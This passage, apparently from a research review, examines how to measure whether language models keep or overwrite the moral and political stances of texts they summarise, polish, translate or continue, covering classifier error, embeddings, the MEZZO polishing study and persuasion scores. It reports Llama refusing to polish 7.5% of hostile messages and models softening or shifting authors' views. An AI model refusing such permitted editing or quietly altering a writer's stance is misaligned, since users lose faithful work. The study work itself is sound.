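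Human labels are an unreliable standard too. The agreement figures in Skorski and Landowska imply that two crowd workers agreed about two thirds of the time on whether a news extract expressed care, while coin tosses would agree half the time. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained a classifier that took into account which annotator's label it was predicting, and its average F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from consistent differences between people, not carelessness. A majority label hides those differences, especially for authority, loyalty and sanctity, where agreement was lowest.

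Classifiers can also measure retention, which is how well a signal can be recovered from the output relative to the source text. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) trained one classifier on English posts and another on Polish translations of them, using the same human labels for both, and compared their accuracy. If the second is nearly as accurate, the signal has survived, but the values may still have changed. For example, if a model always replaced "sacred" with "traditional", a classifier trained on its outputs could learn that "traditional" indicates sanctity, and retention would look perfect.

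### Why a reversed sentence can look almost the same

Two other instruments need no labels. The first is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual way to compare a source text *a* with an output *b* is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of the words in the source text that are the word *w*, let *Q*(*w*) be the same share for the output, and let *M*(*w*) be the average of the two. Then

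JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)],

where each sum runs over all the words and a word with a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

The table compares three possible outputs with the source sentence "The council was right to repeal the bylaw." The cosines use a simple embedding that lists how often each word occurs.

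| Output | Stance | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council was not right to repeal the bylaw. | Reversed | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| The council was reckless to repeal the bylaw. | Reversed | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Councillors did well when they scrapped that rule. | Kept | 0 | 1 |

Both measures wrongly rate the reversals as nearly identical to the source and the faithful paraphrase as unrelated. They can also completely miss a reversal made by changing only the word order. For example, "Trade matters more than compassion" and "Compassion matters more than trade" have a divergence of 0.

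Modern embeddings are far better at recognising paraphrases, but many still handle negation badly. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer to the headline, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. A single "not" is an even smaller part of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example about research grants in which two nearly identical sentences score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98.

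Embeddings are more useful for finding out whether many changes have something in common. Subtracting the source text's embedding from the output's gives an arrow whose length is the size of the change. The average of many such arrows stays long only if the model's edits go in similar directions, because arrows that point in all directions mostly cancel. Abdulhai and colleagues compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted these arrows for 86 student essays. They also analyzed the essays with NRC, LIWC and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

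But arrows that share a direction could point toward an opinion or merely toward more formal prose. To tell which, one could embed letters that support the fines and letters that oppose them, then measure how far each output moves along the line between the two groups' averages. This only works if the two groups are similar in style.

### The choice of value scheme

Any method that labels the values in a text needs a list of values to choose from. The table shows what four common schemes would probably record if a summary of the park letter kept the call for repeal but left out the cruelty.

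| Scheme | What it records about a text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | A position on one scale | No change |
| Moral foundations | Which of five moral concerns appear | Care weakens or disappears |
| Schwartz's basic values | Which of ten values appear, such as benevolence, security, tradition and power | Benevolence weakens or disappears |
| Survey items | An answer to a fixed question | No change, unless a question covers punishing homeless people |

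Left and right are partly a matter of convention. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) has a table for converting positions in eight policy areas into left or right labels. Opposing a restrictive migration policy counts as left, so Merkel's defence of taking in refugees would be a left-wing text, although she led a centre-right party. A text that supports a larger welfare state as well as law and order would get one left label and one right label.

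Moral foundations show what a text is concerned about, but not what it concludes. A letter defending the fines because rough sleepers frighten elderly residents would also be labelled as care, so the label could stay the same even if the letter's position were completely reversed. The original five foundations also leave out liberty, which *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists among the proposed additions. They therefore have no obvious label for the right to armed self-defence that GPT-3 introduced in its summary of the Australian gun law.

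The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list is longer, but some texts still don't fit it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people and models drew from the same stories, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash label them with Schwartz's ten values. The two labellers agreed on 85.3% of the individual labels, but GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human-written morals, while Gemini found none in only 4.8%. Both found at least one value in over 97% of the machine-written morals. So if a model replaced an unusual moral with a more conventional one, this scheme could make it look as though the model had added a value to a text that had none.

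Survey questions are precisely worded and have national results for comparison, but few texts contain answers to them. Skórski notes that questionnaires are good for profiling people but don't apply to ordinary writing, whose authors have never filled one in. A researcher has to pick the closest question, which may be a poor match, as the abortion question was for the UN text.

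## How can a real loss of values be told from error and ordinary editing?

If a third of a model's outputs get different labels from their source texts, the model has not necessarily overwritten the values in a third of the texts, because some labels will be wrong and some differences will come from changes any editor would make.

### How many changes would a faithful model seem to make?

Suppose a classifier sorts texts into for, against and neutral, and is right 85% of the time. Its errors are evenly spread, so it picks each wrong label 7.5% of the time. It now labels two texts with the same stance, such as the park letter and a faithful summary of it. The labels match if the classifier is right both times (0.85² = 0.7225) or makes the same mistake both times (2 × 0.075² = 0.01125). If its errors are independent, the probability that the labels differ is

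1 − 0.85² − 2 × 0.075² ≈ 0.266.

A model that kept every stance would therefore seem to change about 27% of them.

The classifier would give different labels to two texts with different stances about 87% of the time, and to two texts with the same stance about 27% of the time. If *d* is the share of stances that the model really changed, the share that seem to change is 0.266(1 − *d*) + 0.867*d*. The invented transition table in the previous section had 33 apparent changes in 100 texts, which would correspond to about 11 real ones.

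Real errors are seldom fully independent. A classifier that misses the irony in a letter will probably miss it again in a lightly edited copy, so the two labels will match even though both are wrong. The 27% figure is therefore a better guide for summaries and heavy rewrites than for grammar edits.

Evenly spread classifier errors create a false direction of drift if only the outputs go through the classifier, as with the abortion tweets described earlier. Of 40 faithful summaries of letters against the fines, the classifier would label about three neutral and three in favour. Of 40 faithful summaries of letters in favour, it would label about three neutral and three against, so the model would seem to pull both sides toward the middle. This doesn't happen if the same classifier labels both the letters and the summaries and errs equally often on each.

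### Correcting for the errors

The obvious remedy is to label each text several times. Three independent labels and a majority vote would raise accuracy from 85% to about 95%, and cut the false changes from 27% to about 10%. But repeated labels from one model are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times for each answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent ratings that *N* correlated ones are worth is

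*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Repetition removes the randomness in a model's answers but not the mistakes it makes every time.

Adding other models gives limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging software.

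Human checks work better. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used a language model to sort 17.7 million tweets into antagonising, critical or neither, and people labelled a random 1,000 of them. The study then used prediction-powered inference, which takes the classifier's share for a category across the full set and adds the human share minus the classifier's share in the sample. Suppose a classifier calls 30% of all outputs neutral. In the checked sample, it calls 32% neutral and people call 24% neutral. The corrected share is 30 + (24 − 32) = 22%.

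*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related correction that stays valid however biased the classifier is, as long as researchers know each text's chance of being in the sample that people label. Just replacing the wrong labels in that sample would leave the bias in the labels of all the other texts. A study of value drift needs separate corrections for the source texts and the outputs, because a classifier may misread a model's prose more often than a person's. These corrections apply only to the totals, so to correct a preservation rate, people have to label both texts in a sample of source-output pairs.

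### Testing a judge on known pairs

Researchers can also measure a judge's errors with pairs of texts known to match or differ in meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". In one version the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each passage kept the meaning of the original. Every approval in this table is a mistake because every passage contains a changed claim.

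| Judge | Only the claim changed | Rest reworded too | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek approved one rewrite even though it described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Giving judges a checklist that included negation, frequency and certainty was an easy and effective fix. But summaries and translations reword everything, so a judge that spots single edits may still miss a change of values in them.

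But a judge could also do well on this test by rejecting every rewrite. The judges in the study accepted 909 of 924 unchanged passages, but these differed from the originals only in a heading, so the result is weak evidence about how often judges wrongly reject reworded text. Measuring that would require faithful paraphrases that people had checked. Using those paraphrases alongside the pairs in this test, researchers could replace the 27% and 87% in the calculation above with measured rates.

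A judge can also compare two texts directly, which avoids subtracting one noisy label from another. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts stated a finding with more certainty, without revealing which was the original. They repeated the question with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but that is a low standard because people agreed so little on this task.

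### What would ordinary editing have done?

Perfect labels would still leave the question of whether the model did anything unusual. Several controls help to answer it.

- Revisions by the human author show how much a text changes without a model, which is why Abdulhai and colleagues compared model edits with the students' own second drafts. Authors can change their minds, however, so this baseline may include changes that a model has no business making.
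- In back-translation, software translates a text into another language and then back again. This rewords the text without trying to improve it, so it gives some idea of what paraphrasing costs by itself.
- Several outputs per source text show whether a model changes that text consistently or only now and then. By the formula above, five outputs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, so it is usually better to add more source texts than more outputs.
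- Source texts from all sides help to separate a pull toward one side from a pull toward the middle. They should also match in tone. If the letters against the fines happen to be angrier, a model that tones down anger will seem biased against them.
- A judge from another model family avoids any tendency to favour its own relatives. Kim and colleagues found judges that overrated the accuracy of models from the same developer.

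*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) follows a strict version of the last rule, in which no model classifies a text it rewrote. Other studies are less careful. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to label essays that people had written with GPT-4o-mini, and Skórski had Claude Sonnet check translations by Claude Sonnet. Even the strict rule does not make a judge independent, because models from different developers share many errors.

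Controls can change the size of a result considerably. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used software that, 81.5% of the time, correctly identified which of 50 bloggers had written a post. After a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote the posts to be clearer and more professional, accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered it by about as much. An ordinary grammar corrector, which generates no new prose, lowered it by only 15 points. The grammar corrector presumably changes fewer words, so the comparison is not quite fair, and Malik and Awan call for a comparison with human edits that change as much text as the model's.

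The result also depended on which features of the text the software used. On news articles its score fell by only one point, because each journalist covered a regular beat and the software could identify the author from the topic. A stance classifier can go wrong in the same way. If most letters in favour of the fines mention shops, a classifier may rely on those mentions and miss that a summary has dropped the argument.

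### MEZZO: polishing as a channel

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) combines several of these controls in a set of tests called MEZZO. The tests measure social signals such as hostility and politeness, not moral or political values, but much of their design would also work for those values.

Chen and Chen treat a polishing model as a channel between writer and reader that may distort the message. A writer in some state *s*, such as a degree of hostility, writes a message *m*. The polishing model Π rewrites it as Π(*m*), and a reader ρ estimates *s* from the text. Nobody can observe *s* directly, so the study mostly relies on people's ratings of the original messages.

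Chen and Chen used 33,841 English messages from seven public collections, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. The messages cover six social signals: toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, distress, empathy and irony. Sentiment and topic serve as controls because polishing should not change them. Four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B) polished each message once, and translation software translated each message into German and back. Chen and Chen scored the messages mainly with RoBERTa, an older language model they trained to predict the human ratings from the original messages.

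They calculate retention from the reader's accuracy on the polished and the original messages:

Ret(Π) = corr(ρ(Π(*m*)), *s*) / corr(ρ(*m*), *s*).

For most signals, corr is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the reader puts the messages in the same order as the human ratings. For irony, sentiment and topic, which are categories, the study used other accuracy scores. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 after Llama polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830 = 42%.

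| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 10% | 13% | 25% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity kept | 94% | 90% | 76% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness kept | 97% | 95% | 90% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress kept | 101% | 98% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Emotion intensity kept | 98% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Empathy kept | 105% | 107% | 108% | 95% | 100% |
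| Irony kept | 101% | 101% | 100% | 101% | 97% |
| Sentiment kept | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Topic kept | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Models that edited more retained less of the original text's toxicity and politeness, with much smaller losses on other measures. Across these five conditions and nine others with different requests, for every ten percent of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress and less than one for everything else.

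Rewording alone does not seem to explain the loss of toxicity. Back-translation changed 21% of the words and kept 92% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% and kept only 76%. The evidence is weaker for politeness, where back-translation kept 89% of the signal and Qwen2.5-7B kept 90%. Any paraphrase with that level of editing might lose a similar amount of politeness.

The words that disappeared help explain the difference. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. It turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Many people who ask for polish would be happy with that change. A word like "cruel" in the park letter is a harder case, because it is harsh but also expresses the writer's moral judgement.

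Chen and Chen also asked the models to keep the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity. Qwen3-14B then kept all of the toxicity signal, but it did so by changing only 2% of the words. Llama still changed 37% of the words, yet it kept 64% of the toxicity signal, up from 42%, and 74% of the politeness signal, up from 67%. A request can therefore affect which words a model changes as well as how many.

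Llama refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, and nearly all of those were hostile. The 42% figure excludes these refusals, and it would fall to 31% if each refusal were counted as the message the reader received. The choice of whether to count refusals will also arise in studies of moral views if models refuse to edit the most extreme texts.

All four models are far weaker than the best ones of December 2026, and Chen and Chen did not test any proprietary models.

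### Where on the scale does the loss occur?

Retention depends only on the order of the messages, so it can miss a large change. In the first section's example of the majority-prior formula, every letter against the fines becomes milder, but the order stays the same, so retention is 100%.

The compression curve fills this gap. For each level of the human rating, let *g* be the reader's average score for the original messages and *h* its average score for the polished ones. Chen and Chen fit two straight lines that meet at a point τ:

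*h* ≈ *a* + β₋ min(*g* − τ, 0) + β₊ max(*g* − τ, 0).

The slope is β₋ below τ and β₊ above it. If polishing changed nothing, both slopes would be 1. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the slopes at 1 but raise the line. The majority-prior example, with *w* at 0.25, would give a slope of 0.75 on both sides.

For toxicity under Llama, the slope was 0.59 at the mild end and 0.06 at the hostile end. Beyond τ, the reader scored very hostile messages barely higher than moderately hostile ones. Politeness was also preserved least at the rude end, where the slope was 0.42, compared with 0.88 at the polite end. Polished messages seemed more distressed than the originals at every level, however, with the largest increase for calm writers. A signal's average level can therefore rise while the differences between writers shrink.

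Grouping the messages by human rating also helps avoid the false drift seen in texts chosen for their extreme scores (described in the first section), because the reader's chance errors don't affect the grouping.

### Shift or collapse?

A reader that has seen only unpolished messages may do badly on messages polished by a language model for either of two reasons. The model may have consistently changed how hostility is expressed, in a way a reader could learn to correct for, which Chen and Chen call a shift. Or it may have turned different messages into nearly the same text, so that no reader could tell them apart, which they call a collapse.

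To separate the two, they trained a new reader on polished messages, using the ratings of the originals. For toxicity under Llama, this raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, against 0.830 for the original reader on the original messages. The share of the loss that the new reader recovered was

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 39%.

Retraining recovered 54% of the loss for politeness but none for emotion intensity or distress, where the losses were smaller. The study also had Qwen3-14B rate the messages without any special training. Telling it that a language model had polished the text, and asking what the original writer felt, recovered only 6% of its loss on toxicity.

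A better reader might recover some of the other 61% of the toxicity signal, since the new one had fewer than 4,000 training messages. Chen and Chen trained each reader only once, so luck plays some part in the scores. On irony, the retrained reader scored 0.852 on polished text, while the original reader scored 0.805 on the originals. Polishing can't add information about whether the writer was being ironic, so training alone can produce a difference of about 0.05. The remaining gap for toxicity is 0.30, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

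### Could the same design measure moral stance?

No published study appears to have applied the whole design to moral or political stance. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* comes closest. It trained classifiers to predict people's moral concerns or political party from their writing, then tested them on versions that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro had rewritten. According to *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, the moral concerns came from questionnaires filled in by Facebook users whose posts were studied, and the parties were those of 710 members of the US Congress.

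Rewriting lowered the classifiers' average F1 score from 0.640 to 0.578 for moral concerns and from 0.664 to 0.591 for party. Random guessing would have scored 0.521 and 0.490, so the classifiers kept only 48% of their advantage over guessing for moral concerns and 58% for party. The mistakes were also systematic, since rewritten texts more often seemed to come from Democrats and from people with strong moral concerns.

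The classifiers learned only from original texts, so these results mix shift and collapse. For example, if Democrats in the training data used more formal wording, making every speech more formal would lead the classifiers to label more speakers as Democrats without changing their arguments. A speaker's party is also only a rough guide to what a particular speech says.

Skórski's separate classifiers for original posts and translations were almost equally accurate. This suggests little of the moral signal collapsed, but the comparison can't show whether it shifted.

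A full test could use letters about the park fines from people who also rate their own position from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). A model would edit each letter several times, with back-translation and the writers' own revisions as controls. One reader would learn to estimate the writers' positions from the original letters, and another from the edited ones.

If the model always replaced "cruel" with "unfortunate" and no one else used "unfortunate", the change would be a shift, like the swap of "sacred" for "traditional" in the previous section. If mild opponents already used "unfortunate", they and the strong opponents would look alike, and the change would be a collapse. The compression curve would then be nearly flat at the "against" end, but it would keep its slope at the other end if the model softened only the "against" side.

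Even a shift can mislead people. A retrained reader sees only polished text, but a councillor reading the town's mail would see polished and unpolished letters together, without knowing which were which. Chen and Chen simulated such a mixture, with half of the messages polished by Llama. Ranking the messages by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile writers who had written unaided, but only 6% of those whose messages Llama had polished. A councillor looking for the strongest objections to the fines could similarly overlook people who had used a model.

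## Does a model continuing a text keep to its point of view?

When a user asks for a summary or an edit, the request makes the source text the standard for the output. A model often continues a text without any such request. If a base model receives the first half of the park letter, what it writes next depends only on that half and on what the model learned from its training data. No instruction, length limit or change of language affects the output, so continuation is the most direct way to compare the influence of a source text with that of a model's prior.

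### The contest in odds

Suppose that there are two common views on a subject, A and B, and that without a source text the model would favour A nine times out of ten. Its prior odds are 9 to 1 for A. It then receives the opening of a text whose wording is four times as likely to come from a supporter of B as from a supporter of A. An ideal reasoner would multiply the odds:

(9 / 1) × (1 / 4) = 9 / 4.

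The chance that the writer supports A is then 9 / 13, or 69%. The wording favours B, but more than two thirds of the continuations would still favour A. If the wording favoured B by 20 to 1, the odds of A would be 9 to 20, and the chance of A would fall to 31%.

Here each output takes one side or the other and only the proportions change, whereas in the first section's weighted average every output moved part of the way toward the majority. The prior also has less influence as evidence builds up. Two independent sentences that each favour B by 4 to 1 together favour it by 16 to 1, which brings A down to 36%.

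The model's own words also count as evidence. If the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of A and the model happens to write a sentence that favours A by 4 to 1, the odds return to 9 to 1, and the rest of the text will probably favour A as well. Software that always picks the most probable next word can strengthen this effect, turning a 69% chance of A into nearly 100%.

The park letter calls the fines cruel and asks for their repeal. Hardly any supporter of the fines would write that, so the evidence that the writer opposes them might be thousands to one, and a prior of 9 to 1 should make almost no difference. If a model still changed sides, its prior about the fines would be a poor explanation. The model might instead have treated the letter as finished and started a reply, as GPT-3 seems to have done with some texts. A prior about the issue should matter most when a writer only hints at a view,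 as in de Beauvoir's ironic passage.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

Coin flips are a convenient test because the ideal answer is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that several small open models favoured heads before seeing any flips. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the base models mostly ignored this and kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Actual flips worked much better, and three were enough to improve the predictions considerably, though even a hundred left some error. The models updated in roughly the right way, and most of the remaining error came from their biased priors. They also gave older flips less weight than recent ones.

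If this carries over to prose, the label "a letter against the fines" should affect a base model less than a paragraph of the letter would. A view that the writer states only at the beginning might also have less effect as the text moves on to other topics.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on seven tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often treated a biased coin as though it nearly always landed the same way. In another task, the models saw a viewer's film ratings and had to predict the next one. Larger models were better at working out the type of viewer, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model might similarly recognise that a letter opposes the fines and still continue it badly. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of December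 2026.

### Measuring how far a text moves a model

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores for the influence of a context *c* on a model's answers *a* to a question *q*. The persuasion score compares the probabilities of the answers with and without the context:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)],

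where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*).

The persuasion score has no direction, so a text can score above zero by making the model even more certain of what it already favoured. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fixed this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures movement toward a chosen target σ:

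TPS = *W*(*p*(· | *q*), σ) − *W*(*p*(· | *c*, *q*), σ).

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved between answers to make one distribution match the other. The researcher sets the distances between answers, so a change from "for" to "against" can count for more than a change from "for" to "neutral".

The table applies both scores to the example above, with B as the target and a cost of 1 for moving from A to B. The prior chance of A is 90% in each row.

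| Text | Chance of A afterwards | Persuasion score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B by 4 to 1 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Favours B by 20 to 1 | 31% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Favours A by 11 to 1 | 99% | 0.07 | −0.09 |

Du and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open base models, on 122 kinds of fact, such as countries' official languages. Half of the people, places and other things in the questions were real and half were invented. In the model they studied most closely, answers about the real ones were significantly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). This supports part of the majority-prior hypothesis, since it suggests that a model's answers are harder to change on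 subjects that are common in its training data. But the finding concerns the amount of training text, not which view most of it expressed.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used film ratings. One negative review influenced Qwen2.5-7B more than one positive review did, but the difference disappeared as the number of reviews grew. When they mixed one negative review with nine positive ones, the negative one had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern appeared only in the underlying probabilities, not in the ratings the model gave.

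Their closest test to political values had the model rate sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right. Adding detailed definitions to the prompt moved its ratings toward those of experts by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. Adding five rated examples moved them 0.062 toward the experts' ratings on social issues but 0.072 away on economic ones. However, the model was labelling the sentences rather than continuing them.

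### From facts to values

Both scores need a finite list of answers, and both teams simplified the calculation by looking only at the next token. A continuation can be any text, so a researcher would first have to sort continuations into categories, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for free text.

For the park letter, one could generate 100 continuations from a neutral opening about fines for sleeping in parks and another 100 from the letter itself, then label each continuation as for the fines, neutral or against. Suppose the neutral opening produces 50 for, 30 neutral and 20 against, while the letter produces 10, 20 and 70. If each step on this scale counts as 1, the distance from "all against" is 1.3 for the neutral opening and 0.4 for the letter. The targeted score is the difference, 0.9.

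The remaining 0.4 is a better measure of unfaithfulness than the score. A letter in favour of the fines could score at most 0.7, even if every continuation kept its stance, because the model already leans that way. A text can therefore be well preserved without being very persuasive. The original persuasion score can also fail with small samples. If none of the first 100 texts opposed the fines and some of the second 100 did, the formula would divide by zero. The labelling errors described in the previous section would also affect either score.

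Researchers may want a model to resist false claims in its context. But a model that continues someone's letter should normally follow the letter's values, whether or not they are common, so the target should be the letter's stance.

### Given a side, do models take it?

The survey *Language Model Behavior* concluded in 2023 that models generally adopt the political leaning of their input, but that some stances are more probable from the start. The best-known early example of a strong prior comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), in which researchers gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. About 65% of the completions were violent, according to *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), and violence was much rarer when the prompt named other religious groups. The opening usually introduces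 a joke, so the violence came from the model's associations with the word "Muslims".

*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent completions from InstructGPT, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned. But the rate rose several-fold when the prompts used common names associated with the religions, and ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt. These experiments show how a model's prior can affect its completions when the prompt contains very little. Because the prompts did not express a point of view, the experiments do not show whether a model keeps to one.

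He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, had 36 base and tuned models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, either with no side specified or from a liberal or conservative viewpoint. They then used classifiers to compare the emotions and moral foundations in these tweets with those in real tweets by liberals and conservatives.

For almost all the base models, the words "liberal" and "conservative" made little difference. For most of the tuned models, they made a clear one. This resembles the coin experiment, in which base models ignored a description of the coin but learned from its flips, so a base model might still follow a conservative text well. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts may have been at fault. (A later section covers essays that people wrote with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and evidence that tuning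 can reduce a model's attention to its context.)

On COVID-19, all the tuned models matched the emotions of liberals better than those of conservatives, even when the prompt asked for a conservative tweet. He et al. suggest that liberals dominated social media discussion of the pandemic and therefore the training data, which would be a majority prior. They found no significant tilt on abortion, an older issue that people have debated in many places besides social media. However, they measured tone rather than stance. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 expressed much less anger and disgust than people did unless the prompt asked for a conservative view. If conservatives were angrier about masks, a model that expressed little anger would seem liberal whatever position it argued for.

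Newer models usually take the side they are given. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, to write about 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election, using 77 kinds of writing task. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% of a model's texts supported it on average. When the prompt called it a bad idea, 97% to 99% opposed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human coders' labels.

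The models differed more when the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50. On a proposal to require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), and the other five averaged about 0. The six companies probably trained their models on much of the same web text, so the majority view in that text is unlikely to explain such differences by itself.

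Signals much weaker than a request, such as the choice of a term, can also shift a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Across all ten models, answers to the two wordings differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, each closer to the side that tends to use the term. The models moved toward the view in the text, which is the opposite of overwriting it.

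Other priors are harder to change. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 issues. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model's stance stayed the same across all the prompting methods tested. Both of these experiments asked for opinions, so neither shows what would happen to an author's argument.

### Stories and characters

Writing fiction is closer to continuing a text because the model has to develop the material it is given. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four open models (from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3 families) write about 13,000 stories from 414 proverbs in 15 languages. They compared stories based on an original English or Arabic proverb with stories based on its counterpart in another language.

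The embeddings of the paired stories were similar, and the researchers concluded that the lesson largely survived while the characters and their roles changed. For example, "More haste, less speed" produced a story about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails. The version based on a translation was about a café worker who stays calm and succeeds. In the stories based on translations, characters who were acted upon were also less associated with power, while the association was about the same for those who acted.

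Among 500 of the most similar pairs, 96% differed in how much agency their characters had, and 69% shifted power between characters. But the researchers selected these pairs partly because their characters and roles had changed, so the percentages do not apply to the whole collection. Two stories from the same proverb in the same language would also have different characters, and a fair estimate would have to subtract that variation.

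Similarity between two stories is also weak evidence that either is faithful to the proverb. Given "Ignorance is bliss", one model wrote about an entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in an AI system, and another wrote about an artist who benefits from learning new techniques. Alshaalan and colleagues count the lesson as preserved, but both stories seem to favor knowledge over ignorance, so they may share a lesson that contradicts the proverb.

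Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, came closer to testing opposed moral positions. They gave models a character's profile and a scene to continue as that character. The test had 200 characters at each of four moral levels. A language model did the scoring, starting at 5 and deducting points for lapses from the character.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
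| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

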